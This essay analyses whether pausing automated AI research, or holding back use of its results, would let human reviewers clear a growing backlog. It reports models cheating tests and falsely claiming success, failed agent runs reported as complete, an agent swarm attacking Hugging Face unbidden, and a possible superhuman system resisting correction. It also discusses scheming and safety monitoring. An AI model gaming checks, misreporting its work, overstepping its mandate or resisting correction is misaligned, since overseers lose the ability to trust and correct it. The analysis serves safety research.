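# Pausing automated AI research so human review can catch up with its backlog

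## What piles up when AI systems do research

Automated AI research is research on AI systems, including their safety, in which AI agents choose, run and write up much of the work. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a code runner or a search engine, so that it can carry out long tasks. Agents can now produce code, experimental results and proofs faster than people can check them, so unchecked work piles up. A production pause would halt the agents until human reviewers had caught up. Whether a pause would help depends on what work is waiting for review and why the reviewers fell behind.

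### The Purdue experiment

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe how they accumulated such a pile. At Purdue University, they gave groups of coding agents a research scope but no scientific ideas in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. In a sixth area, catalysis, they asked the agents only to propose laboratory experiments. A scope could be as narrow as one family of quantum algorithms or as wide as mixed-integer nonlinear programming, a branch of optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers.

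The agents also got a collection of papers, which they had usually built themselves, the field's solvers and computers, and permission to install whatever else they wanted. Their standing instruction, as the two authors summarize it, was to "make real, correct, useful progress, and do not stop." They were to treat a publishable result as a milestone and keep working. A fresh agent with no memory of the work had to review every result, and the agents had to correct any problems it found. The authors started and restarted sessions and decided when to ask for papers or formal proofs, but they did not correct any of the science.

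Most runs used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which were among the strongest models on public sale in September 2026. The earliest runs used the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Everything ran on one machine, through four subscriptions that together cost 800 US dollars a month. The authors roughly estimate that the first four weeks would have cost more than 15,000 dollars at the providers' metered prices. Thousands of agents took part, including those that other agents started.

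Within weeks the agents had produced material for 45 papers and 8 programs of catalysis experiments. Of the 45 papers, 22 are complete drafts, 9 share one long summary document and 14 are only notes. The written-up part runs to about 1,700 pages. Most of the claimed advances are modest, such as a sharp constant where the literature had a general bound. A few are bolder, including claimed disproofs of published conjectures. The authors expect the drafts to do about as well as a batch of human submissions, so some would need major revision and some would not survive review. They say they have not established this.

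Some of the work has passed a machine check, a test that a computer can settle, such as a rerun of a computation, an automated test or a formal proof check. For formal proofs, the agents used Lean, a language in which proofs are written as code and a small program checks every step. The disproof of one conjecture has a Lean proof, and so does a correction to another group's analysis of a quantum algorithm. But a Lean proof shows only that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, and the authors had not yet checked for themselves that the formal statements match the claims in the drafts.

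Machine checks can also fail because the checking program has errors. The agents wrote a pipeline that computes lower bounds for optimization problems and attaches a certificate to each bound, a file of evidence that a separate program can verify. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the verifying program had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired the program and withdrew the claim. When they rechecked the old bounds, 188 passed, and a new campaign certified 203. Nobody showed any of the bounds to be false, but some of the certificates were weaker evidence than they had seemed.

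The authors found no major scientific error in the part of the corpus they read, but they do not treat this as evidence about the rest. Their main observation is that the agents "produced results faster than we could review them," and they estimate that a full review would take months of work. In one run, the agents wrote more notes on the first day than the authors could read in a week.

Only two people reviewed the work, and only the optimization part was in their own field. A larger team of specialists would have read faster, but the agents could also have worked faster. The authors estimate that most of the calendar time was spent waiting for the subscriptions' usage caps to reset. The backlog therefore grew under something like a rate cap, a standing limit on how much anyone may produce or submit per period, though nobody had set the usage caps with reviewers in mind.

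### How much of AI research agents already do

Optimization theory suits AI agents because it needs little more than a computer, whereas AI research involves experiments on expensive hardware and much of it happens inside companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the public evidence on automating AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from those companies. The 2026 figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are such releases.

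According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores quality. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck as more code moves around the organization, which is the nearest thing to a laboratory reporting its own backlog.

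In September Anthropic tried to measure the research as well as the code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company rated its AI research and development on a scale from the research organization Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). In August 2026 Claude was at AL4 for 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", means that the model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least handles large portions of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

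About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 of their transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. These figures give a sense of how much of the agents' work people look at, but they don't measure the backlog of unreviewed research, because the monitors look for threats and bad behavior, not scientific mistakes.

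OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses different measures. The company says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. But people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI warns that its measurements are preliminary.

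The share of merged code, the share of rated work and the ratio of running hours can't be compared directly, and none of them counts results waiting for review. Staff estimates are even less reliable. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, but Anthropic expects the true figure to be lower. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing and partly because people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. Outside checking may improve, as Anthropic plans to embed third-party evaluators with access comparable to that of its own employees (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

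METR has since investigated Anthropic with unusually deep access. In November 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi described METR's conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR estimates that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work on AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Even with an interval that wide, an outsider's estimate deserves more weight than a company's. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, where a shortage of reviewers would presumably show up.

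All of this leaves open whether the research is any good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the same starting point as two human teams who were preparing conference papers. The agent did a great deal of engineering in six days, but members of those teams reviewed its two papers and rejected both. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have overtaken, so the verdict may not hold today. Even with newer models, though, little agent research is likely to get reviewers as well prepared as these, who had just worked on the same questions themselves.

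### What a reviewer has to settle

A backlog here means research output that no person has reviewed yet. It can include work that has passed agent review, which is review by an AI agent other than the one that produced the work. At Purdue, every result had been through at least one agent review before the authors saw it.

A reviewer has to decide whether each item is correct, new, useful and safe to use, and the answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a semi-autonomous screening of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that graders assessed, 63 were correct and only 13 were meaningful. Novelty is hard to establish because reviewers can't compare a result with literature they can't access, so "new" means only that a search of the accessible literature found no earlier match.

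Whether a result is safe to use matters more in AI research than in most fields, because the results go into building the next system. One of Anthropic's own examples shows how a correct result can still be unsafe to rely on. The company gave AI agents an unsolved safety problem, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. Even if a reviewer had rerun everything and confirmed the 97%, a team that adopted the method for production-scale models because of that score would have made a mistake, since the method did not transfer cleanly to them.

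The backlog consists of code, experiment logs, write-ups and proofs. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that picks its own question and carries it through to a revised paper. Its release contains five papers, supported by plans, event records, lists of claims, reviews with responses, and code. AI reviewers have graded the papers, but their grades have not been calibrated against human decisions.

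The kinds of material differ greatly in how much reading they require. A machine-checked proof requires comparatively little, because the reader can skip the proof and compare the formal statement and its definitions with the claim. Automated tests settle some questions about code. Logs require the most reading. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) concludes that in complex systems the recorded reasoning steps and tool calls are too extensive for human review, which pushes reviewers toward the agent's own write-up of what it did. That write-up can be badly wrong. On a benchmark of 97 scientific workflows that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, three quarters of the failed runs in one widely used agent program ended with a message that the work was complete.

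### Stopping the agents, or stopping the use of their results

Someone who wants to give reviewers more time could ask for a production pause or a hold on use. In a production pause, the agents stop producing new research while people review what exists, so the backlog stops growing. Under a pause, the Purdue researchers would have switched off the runs until they had worked through all 53 items. A hold on use lets production continue, and the backlog grow, but limits how far a bad result can spread by forbidding anyone to build on unreviewed results, train on them or deploy them. Under a hold, the pipeline's 269 certified bounds would have stayed out of all further work until a person had checked them, while the agents went on to other problems.

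Reviewers may be behind because they lack time or because they cannot follow the work, and more hours would help them find the errors only in the first case. In one formalization in kinetic theory, a human reader noticed that a theorem Lean had accepted was trivially true, because the class of functions it referred to contained only the zero function. A trained reader with time to study the definitions can find such a flaw. By contrast, the referees of the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, spent years on it and could not certify it; a computer later checked it instead. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that they lack the time, "and for some results perhaps the ability", to decide what deserves trust.

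What a pause could achieve then comes down to three questions.

Whether a pause improves safety depends on how much the detection rate rises when reviewers have more time. The detection rate is the probability that a reviewer who examines a flawed result finds the flaw. If it barely rises, the pause mainly increases the number of results that reviewers sign off on.

Whether the review queue ever clears depends on the clearance rate and on how fast the agents produce results after they restart. The clearance rate is the number of results that human reviewers can check per unit of time at a stated depth of review.

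People who cannot read the whole backlog will resort to triage, quickly sorting results into those that get careful review, those that get little and those they drop. For selective deep review, in which they carefully check only part of the backlog, they can choose results by triage or at random. Either way, most of the backlog goes unread, so the protection depends on how likely the important errors are to be in the part somebody reads.

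## The view that reviewers need time and a pause gives it to them

The two reviewers at Purdue had months of reading ahead of them, and the agents added more every day they ran. The obvious remedy is to switch the agents off for those months. In the summer and autumn of 2026, many people inside the AI companies came to a broader version of this view, that AI is improving faster than anyone can understand it and people need time to catch up. They set it out in an open letter by employees of AI companies, an essay by the head of Anthropic and a set of guidelines from OpenAI. In all three, they asked for something other than a halt in research until reviewers have caught up, so someone arguing for a production pause can use their reasons but can't count them as supporters.

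### What the calls for more time ask for

More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints the full text. The signatories' only request is that the US government support international work on the technical means and rules the world would need "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the option to pace development, but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they do not call for a stop or a pause.

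Their reason is that AI research may soon be automated enough to accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They would use the time to address risks, develop security measures and "strengthen oversight". "Oversight" is the letter's closest reference to human review, and the letter doesn't mention reviewers or a backlog of results. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the letter is too mild, asked how oversight was supposed to solve the problem. He worries about self-improving machines that no human measure could constrain, and a better-staffed review process would do little against those.

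Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on companies to slow capability improvements now so that risk prevention can keep up. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI, which "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, a target nobody had given them.

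He proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. The embedded evaluators, who are human reviewers of a kind, would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its models and training processes are aligned, meaning that the models behave as their developers intend. This work differs from refereeing the agents' research.

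Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He later called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The same essay proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. His remedy is closer to a rate cap than to a pause, though he wants to limit the advance of capabilities, not the number of results awaiting review.

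OpenAI's guidelines come closest to making work wait for a reviewer. The guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI wants developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any such run on a frontier model. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that it can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

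*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. People and automated tools check the training datasets. Another team member looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole.

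So OpenAI does want human review before training goes ahead, but only of datasets and an argument about risk. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines also leave out deployment. A company could presumably satisfy the guidelines while it had a large backlog of unreviewed agent research, provided the training run itself looked safe.

The documents are about understanding AI systems and the backlog consists of research results, but in automated AI research those results are used to build the systems. A company that trains its next model with methods nobody has checked will not fully understand that model. The need to understand AI systems is therefore a reason to let reviewers catch up as well as a reason to slow AI.

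### What reviewers would gain from a stop

While the Purdue agents were running, they kept adding to the review queue, so a promise to review everything had no end date. Turning the agents off would give it one, because reviewers working at any rate above zero will eventually clear a queue that has stopped growing.

Clearing the backlog can take a very long time, though. Lermen (2026) estimates in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that 10,000 agents reasoning around the clock at 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second each would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week get through roughly 100 million words a day. If each token counts as a word, they would need about 27 years to read one day of the agents' output.

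Lermen counts every step of the agents' reasoning, but reviewers don't need to read all of that to judge a result, and the write-ups are far shorter. The estimate still means that a pause can clear a queue of this size only if reviewers leave most of the record unread. It is also a reason to pause early, since reviewers will have more to read if the pause comes later.

Many decisions that rest on unreviewed work can wait. For example, a company that waited to adopt the supervision method from Anthropic's experiment until someone had tried it on production-scale models would have lost some time but avoided a mistake. The case for waiting is strongest when nobody can undo the decision. Lermen argues that a strongly superhuman system whose alignment had failed might resist correction and replacement, so developers could no longer count on going back to an earlier model, retraining or pausing.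 They can usually still do these things with weaker systems, though with some losses, so the case for waiting is less strong there.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Amodei points out that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, replies to this kind of worry that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could keep using the current ones, whose uses people have barely explored. That argument supports slowing the frontier, but it is weaker support for a production pause, which would idle research agents that already exist.

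Reviewers also need time to learn enough to judge a result. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the time. In his view, models were then too weak to act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says later in the essay that companies would use the time to run their operations better, work on alignment, study what happens inside models, and test them for longer. Reviewers can't gain that sort of knowledge by reading faster, because people build it up over months of experiments.

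But much of that work now depends on agents. One person thezvi quotes used to think a slowdown was pointless. He changed his mind when he saw how much agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew, and he now thinks six more months might decide how things go. Those months are valuable because the agents would keep working during them. A production pause that covered safety research would give people more time but take away the agents. If the pause exempted safety research, the backlog of safety results, which most need checking, would keep growing. Amodei's proposal mostly avoids this problem because he wants to slow capabilities while alignment work continues.

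The argument also assumes that reviewers use extra time well, which is an empirical question. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation in which people stopped double-checking once the first few rounds of output had proved correct. Reviewers who stop checking for that reason are not short of time.

### How unreviewed errors spread

While a result waits for review, agents may already be building on it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that greater automation could compromise the AI supply chain in ways that are "hard to notice and costly to revert". The paper is mainly concerned with sabotage and misuse, such as agents that plant malware in a developer's infrastructure, but honest mistakes can spread in the same way.

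Flaws could spread quickly from one generation of results to the next. Suppose each result has a 5% chance of containing a flaw of its own. Suppose also that each result after the first generation rests on three results from the previous generation, and that a flaw in any of them makes it flawed too. Then 5% of the first generation is flawed. A second-generation result is sound only if it and its three predecessors are all free of flaws of their own. The chance of that is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so about 19% are flawed. A fourth-generation result depends on 40 results, counting itself (1 + 3 + 9 + 27), so its chance of being sound is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. About 87% of that generation is flawed, even though the agents introduce new flaws at the same rate as they did at the start.

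| Generation | Every flaw passes on | Half of flaws pass on | One flaw in five passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| 3 | 49% | 21% | 9% |
| 4 | 87% | 32% | 10% |

The 5% and the three predecessors are invented numbers that illustrate the mechanism. The calculation also assumes that flaws occur independently and that no two results share an ancestor. In real research programs, many results depend on the same dataset, piece of code, or model with particular blind spots, so flaws cluster. This makes the average share of flawed results lower than in the table, but one flaw in a shared source can undermine a whole program at once. The error in the Purdue verifying program, for example, cast doubt on the entire set of certified bounds.

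The assumption that every flaw passes on to later work is the more doubtful one. In the Purdue case, nobody showed that any of the bounds were false, so the flawed checking may not have made the results wrong. Later work is often still correct despite a mistake in something it cites, and sometimes it exposes the mistake. If half the flaws pass on, the flawed share in the fourth generation is 32% instead of 87%, though it keeps rising and levels off near 79%. If one flaw in five passes on, the share levels off at about 11%, which makes the argument much weaker.

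Review affects the same quantity. If, as before, every flaw passes on unless a reviewer finds and repairs it before anyone builds on the result, the middle column shows the flawed share of each generation as it reaches reviewers who detect 50% of flaws, and the last column shows the share when they detect 80%. Detecting 80% keeps the problem under control, but detecting 50% only slows it down, however long everyone waits for the reviewers.

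In this calculation, the agents don't need to stop producing. The share of flawed results stays down because nobody starts the second generation until someone has reviewed the first, and a hold on use ensures that as well as a production pause does. During a hold, the agents could produce more first-generation results, 5% of them flawed, which would lengthen the backlog without raising the share of flawed results in it. The hold is also safer in one respect, because a company that only stops its agents can still train its next model on the unreviewed results it already has.

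A hold is harder to run, however. Agents that share notes can build on each other's unreviewed findings within hours. A strict hold would forbid that too, which for a long research program would come close to a production pause. A hold also requires tracking where each result is used. Under OpenAI's guidelines, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that they can undo the effects of its output. A company would need the same kind of record for research results to withdraw a flawed one and everything that rests on it.

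Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, suggested something like a hold. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities out of public deployment. This would protect the public from some bad results, but errors would still spread inside the company, where agents use the results to produce more results.

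### The developer who stops alone

A developer who stops to review loses ground to rivals who carry on. The signed statement "Pacing the Frontier" says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the game theory term for a situation in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do.

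Rodriguez explains why automation makes this worse. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. If a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, thousands of copies could work around the clock and do several months' worth of research in that month, improving as they went. The gap would widen throughout the pause. Rodriguez concedes that nobody knows whether full automation would have this effect. But companies already take their rivals into account. She notes that OpenAI said in its 2025 safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

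Rivals' unreviewed errors would probably slow them down to some extent, but they would catch errors in capability research more readily than errors in safety research. Lermen argues that capability research has clear metrics and alignment research mostly lacks them. If a method fails to make a model more capable, the failure shows up in the next benchmark score, even without a reviewer. A mistaken belief that a model is honest may not show up anywhere. So a rival who skipped review could keep most of its speed while mistakes built up in its safety research.

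Most people who want to slow down accept the objection and reply that developers must do it together. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give companies the time while letting them keep their commercial position and the United States keep its lead. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also supported coordinated pacing in a letter of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that it is probably the only mechanism "capable of preventing such a catastrophe", meaning the result of a rush to build highly capable systems before anyone has solved alignment and safety.

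Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, and an OpenAI signatory of the July letter mentions antitrust law in particular. Still, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, as thezvi reported in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI has also proposed international standards that could cover human oversight of automated research, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, though it said these would not automatically lead to licensing or mandatory review before release.

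Governments have been less receptive to a slowdown. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one and that the Chinese side dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had made that reaction likely by insisting that any slowdown must not let China overtake. The two countries have since agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which is much less than an agreement on pace.

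A developer with a lead doesn't have to wait for any of this, because it can use part of its lead to pause. In September thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which was then ahead, hold back its next top models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. OpenAI has already stopped some of its training on its own, in one case for two weeks, although according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), that time went to security and monitoring, not to reviewing research. A lead of a few months might well be long enough for a few weeks of reading, but it might not be long enough for the months that the Purdue researchers estimate for their own corpus.

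If developers did agree to stop together, each would need to know that the others had stopped, and a production pause is easier to verify than a hold on use. An embedded evaluator can see whether research agents are running, but would find it much harder to tell whether a researcher or an agent had borrowed an idea from an unreviewed result.

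## The view that extra time does not help reviewers who cannot follow the work

Even if every developer agreed to stop, the pause would mainly help reviewers who would find the errors if they had more hours (a time limit). It would help less with reviewers who would still miss the errors because they cannot follow the work (a comprehension limit).

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that there is a limit to what reviewers of AI safety research can understand. Its authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper is about how to train research agents and does not discuss pauses, but most of its argument bears on what a pause could achieve.

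### How a safety assessment can be wrong without anyone noticing

The paper starts from a plan that several researchers have proposed in some form. People and today's agents work out how to align the next generation of agents. They combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. In each round, people hand more of the work to the agents.

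Bowkis and colleagues argue that a developer following this plan could become confident that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents are not scheming. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail: the agents could sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next model.

The paper's argument depends on how people judge different research tasks. For crisp tasks, such as writing a proof or the code for an experiment, experts reliably agree on whether the answer is right. Reasonable experts may disagree about fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a paper's results imply. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though the rule for telling is hard to state. The paper focuses on fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, because human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

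Safety research contains many such tasks because nobody can safely test what matters most, which is whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance. Researchers have to measure substitutes, such as a model's answers on an honesty test or the behavior of a weaker model in which they have planted a flaw. Then they have to judge how much the substitute reveals about the real model.

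Scientists in other fields misjudge evidence too. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light was carried by a medium called the luminiferous aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They abandoned the idea after later experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. Safety researchers can't rely on a similar correction, because an overoptimistic assessment may be exposed only when a misaligned model is deployed. A pause would give reviewers more time to read, but they still couldn't run the test that would settle the question.

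The paper argues for all this but reports no experiment of its own. It cites developers' own figures as evidence that agents already produce misleading work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. The authors concede that many such errors are fairly easy to catch at present, so they worry mainly about harder research that agents have yet to take on.

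### Which errors more hours would uncover

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in agents' work should be harder to find than mistakes in human researchers' work. They don't discuss which of these difficulties extra reviewing time would overcome, so the sorting in the table and the reasoning behind it are additions to their argument.

| Why the errors are hard to find | Would more reviewer hours help? | What else reviewers would need |
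|---|---|---|
| There is too much research to check | Yes | Records of what the results have in common |
| Agents make unfamiliar mistakes | Partly | Known examples of those mistakes |
| Results share hidden weaknesses | Partly | Evidence from other methods and other models |
| Training favors work that people approve of | No, with one exception | A test of correctness that doesn't depend on approval |
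| People cannot evaluate the argument | No | A machine check, or an argument they can follow |

Extra time helps most when the problem is the volume of research. Agents that produce more research make more mistakes in total, and reviewers who have to hurry are less likely to catch them. A pause removes the need to hurry. Extra time helps more slowly with checking the links between results. A safety assessment that cites 10 papers has 45 pairs of papers that might share a weakness, and one that cites 1,000 has 499,500. Even checking every pair would not be enough, because a group of papers can depend on one another in ways that no two of them do.

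Reviewers may not know where to look for unfamiliar mistakes. For example, an agent that writes a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer is unlikely to check for it. Hours of ordinary reading might not uncover the mistake, but someone who has seen it once can search every file for it in minutes. Extra time therefore helps if reviewers use it to study how agents go wrong. Reviewers would still miss some leaks. Models can recognize who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so a test's wording could reveal its origin in a way that no reviewer would think to check. The next model may also make different mistakes.

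Agents that share training data, training methods and weights (the numbers a model learns during training) produce results with shared weaknesses. Given time, reviewers can discover that two papers used the same dataset or technique. A blind spot common to all the agents is much harder to see, especially if the reviewers share it, and more hours from the same people won't remove it. The better remedy is to repeat the key results with a different method or another company's model, but that is new research, which a strict production pause would forbid.

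Developers train models partly on human judgements of their work, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of an agent's results are flawed and that reviewers can spot the flaw in 80 of them, a detection rate of 80%. Training then eliminates 76 of those 80 flawed results and none of the other 20. The agent's work is now much better, but reviewers can spot the flaw in only 4 of the remaining 24 flawed results, so the detection rate has fallen to 17% even though the reviewers are as skilled as before.

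More hours would help with the remaining 20 flaws only if they got through solely because the people who judged the work during training were in a hurry. A reviewer who spends a week on a result might well find a flaw that a judge missed in ten minutes. But on the tasks that most worry the authors, people judge wrongly even when they take their time.

More time cannot help reviewers evaluate an argument that is beyond human understanding. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that a way to align superintelligent AI might rest on concepts alien to people, or on rules of thumb a model has learned from vast amounts of data. The referees of the Kepler proof were in a similar position, but a computer could check the proof for them because proof checking is a well-defined task. No proof checker can establish that an honesty test measures honesty. This reason matters least for the work now waiting for review,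 since Bowkis and colleagues present it as a possibility for far more capable systems.

A pause would therefore help most with code, proofs and routine experiments, where the main difficulty is often the volume of work to check. It would help least with judging whether a new model is safe, where an undetected error could do the most harm.

### How correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion

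A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if reviewers have checked every paper behind it and found no mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers written by AI agents, each giving some evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do, but nobody knows this.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming double ten times, to 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

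Now suppose that, even after all ten results are in, there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, the results are not evidence about scheming, and the probability of scheming is still 50%. The overall probability is then 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 5%, roughly fifty times the developer's figure. Another 90 papers relying on the same theory would bring the developer's figure close to zero but leave the true one at about 5%.

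Reviewers could spend a year on the ten papers and correctly approve each one, but to reduce the risk they would have to notice the theory and test it. If a good experiment cut the chance that the theory was wrong from 10% to 1%, the probability of scheming would drop to about 0.6%. Extra time helps much more here if researchers spend it on that experiment than if they spend it rereading the papers.

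Reviewers who suspect a hidden weakness could also trust the agents' work less. If they put the chance of a shared flaw at 50%, their estimate of the risk would be about 25%, and they would presumably not deploy the model. That protects them from false confidence, but they would learn little from the ten papers and lose most of the benefit of automating the research.

Basing the assessment on a handful of the most important papers would not be much safer either. The reviewers would have fewer links to trace, but if an agent picked the papers, the reviewers would have to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

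### Judging the work or judging the agent

Reviewers can also learn something about a result from how it was produced. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can look at the reputations of the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through.

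Most real judgements combine the two. A detective may believe an alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't have made it up. The same details would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were a superintelligence. Similarly, reviewers of human research often have good reason to believe a colleague was honestly trying to get things right. Carlsmith points out that this kind of evidence is harder to get about an AI, so reviewers may have to rely more on the output.

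A production pause gives people time to read outputs, but it could hinder evaluation of the process, because researchers find out how far they can trust an agent largely by running it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, people can grade physics problems of difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives them some evidence about level 3. Researchers can also study a model's internal workings for signs of what it is trying to do. A pause would have to let agents keep running as subjects of such experiments, even if it stopped them from producing other research. Carlsmith also wants agents to do a huge amount of this work themselves, which a pause on safety research would prevent.

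Studying the agent provides evidence about everything it has produced, including the part of the backlog that nobody will read. But a scheming agent could behave well whenever it was tested, and researchers would have to gather much of the evidence again for each new model.

Carlsmith is also more hopeful about how much of the research people can judge directly. He thinks a lot of alignment research resembles biology or physics, where experiments keep correcting ideas and humanity has a fairly good record of telling sound work from unsound. He worries more about what he calls conceptual research, such as a new threat model or an overall strategy, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts won't require major conceptual advances. But he accepts that a safety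 case is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He and the UK researchers therefore disagree mainly about how well people can judge individual results, and much less about the final assessment.

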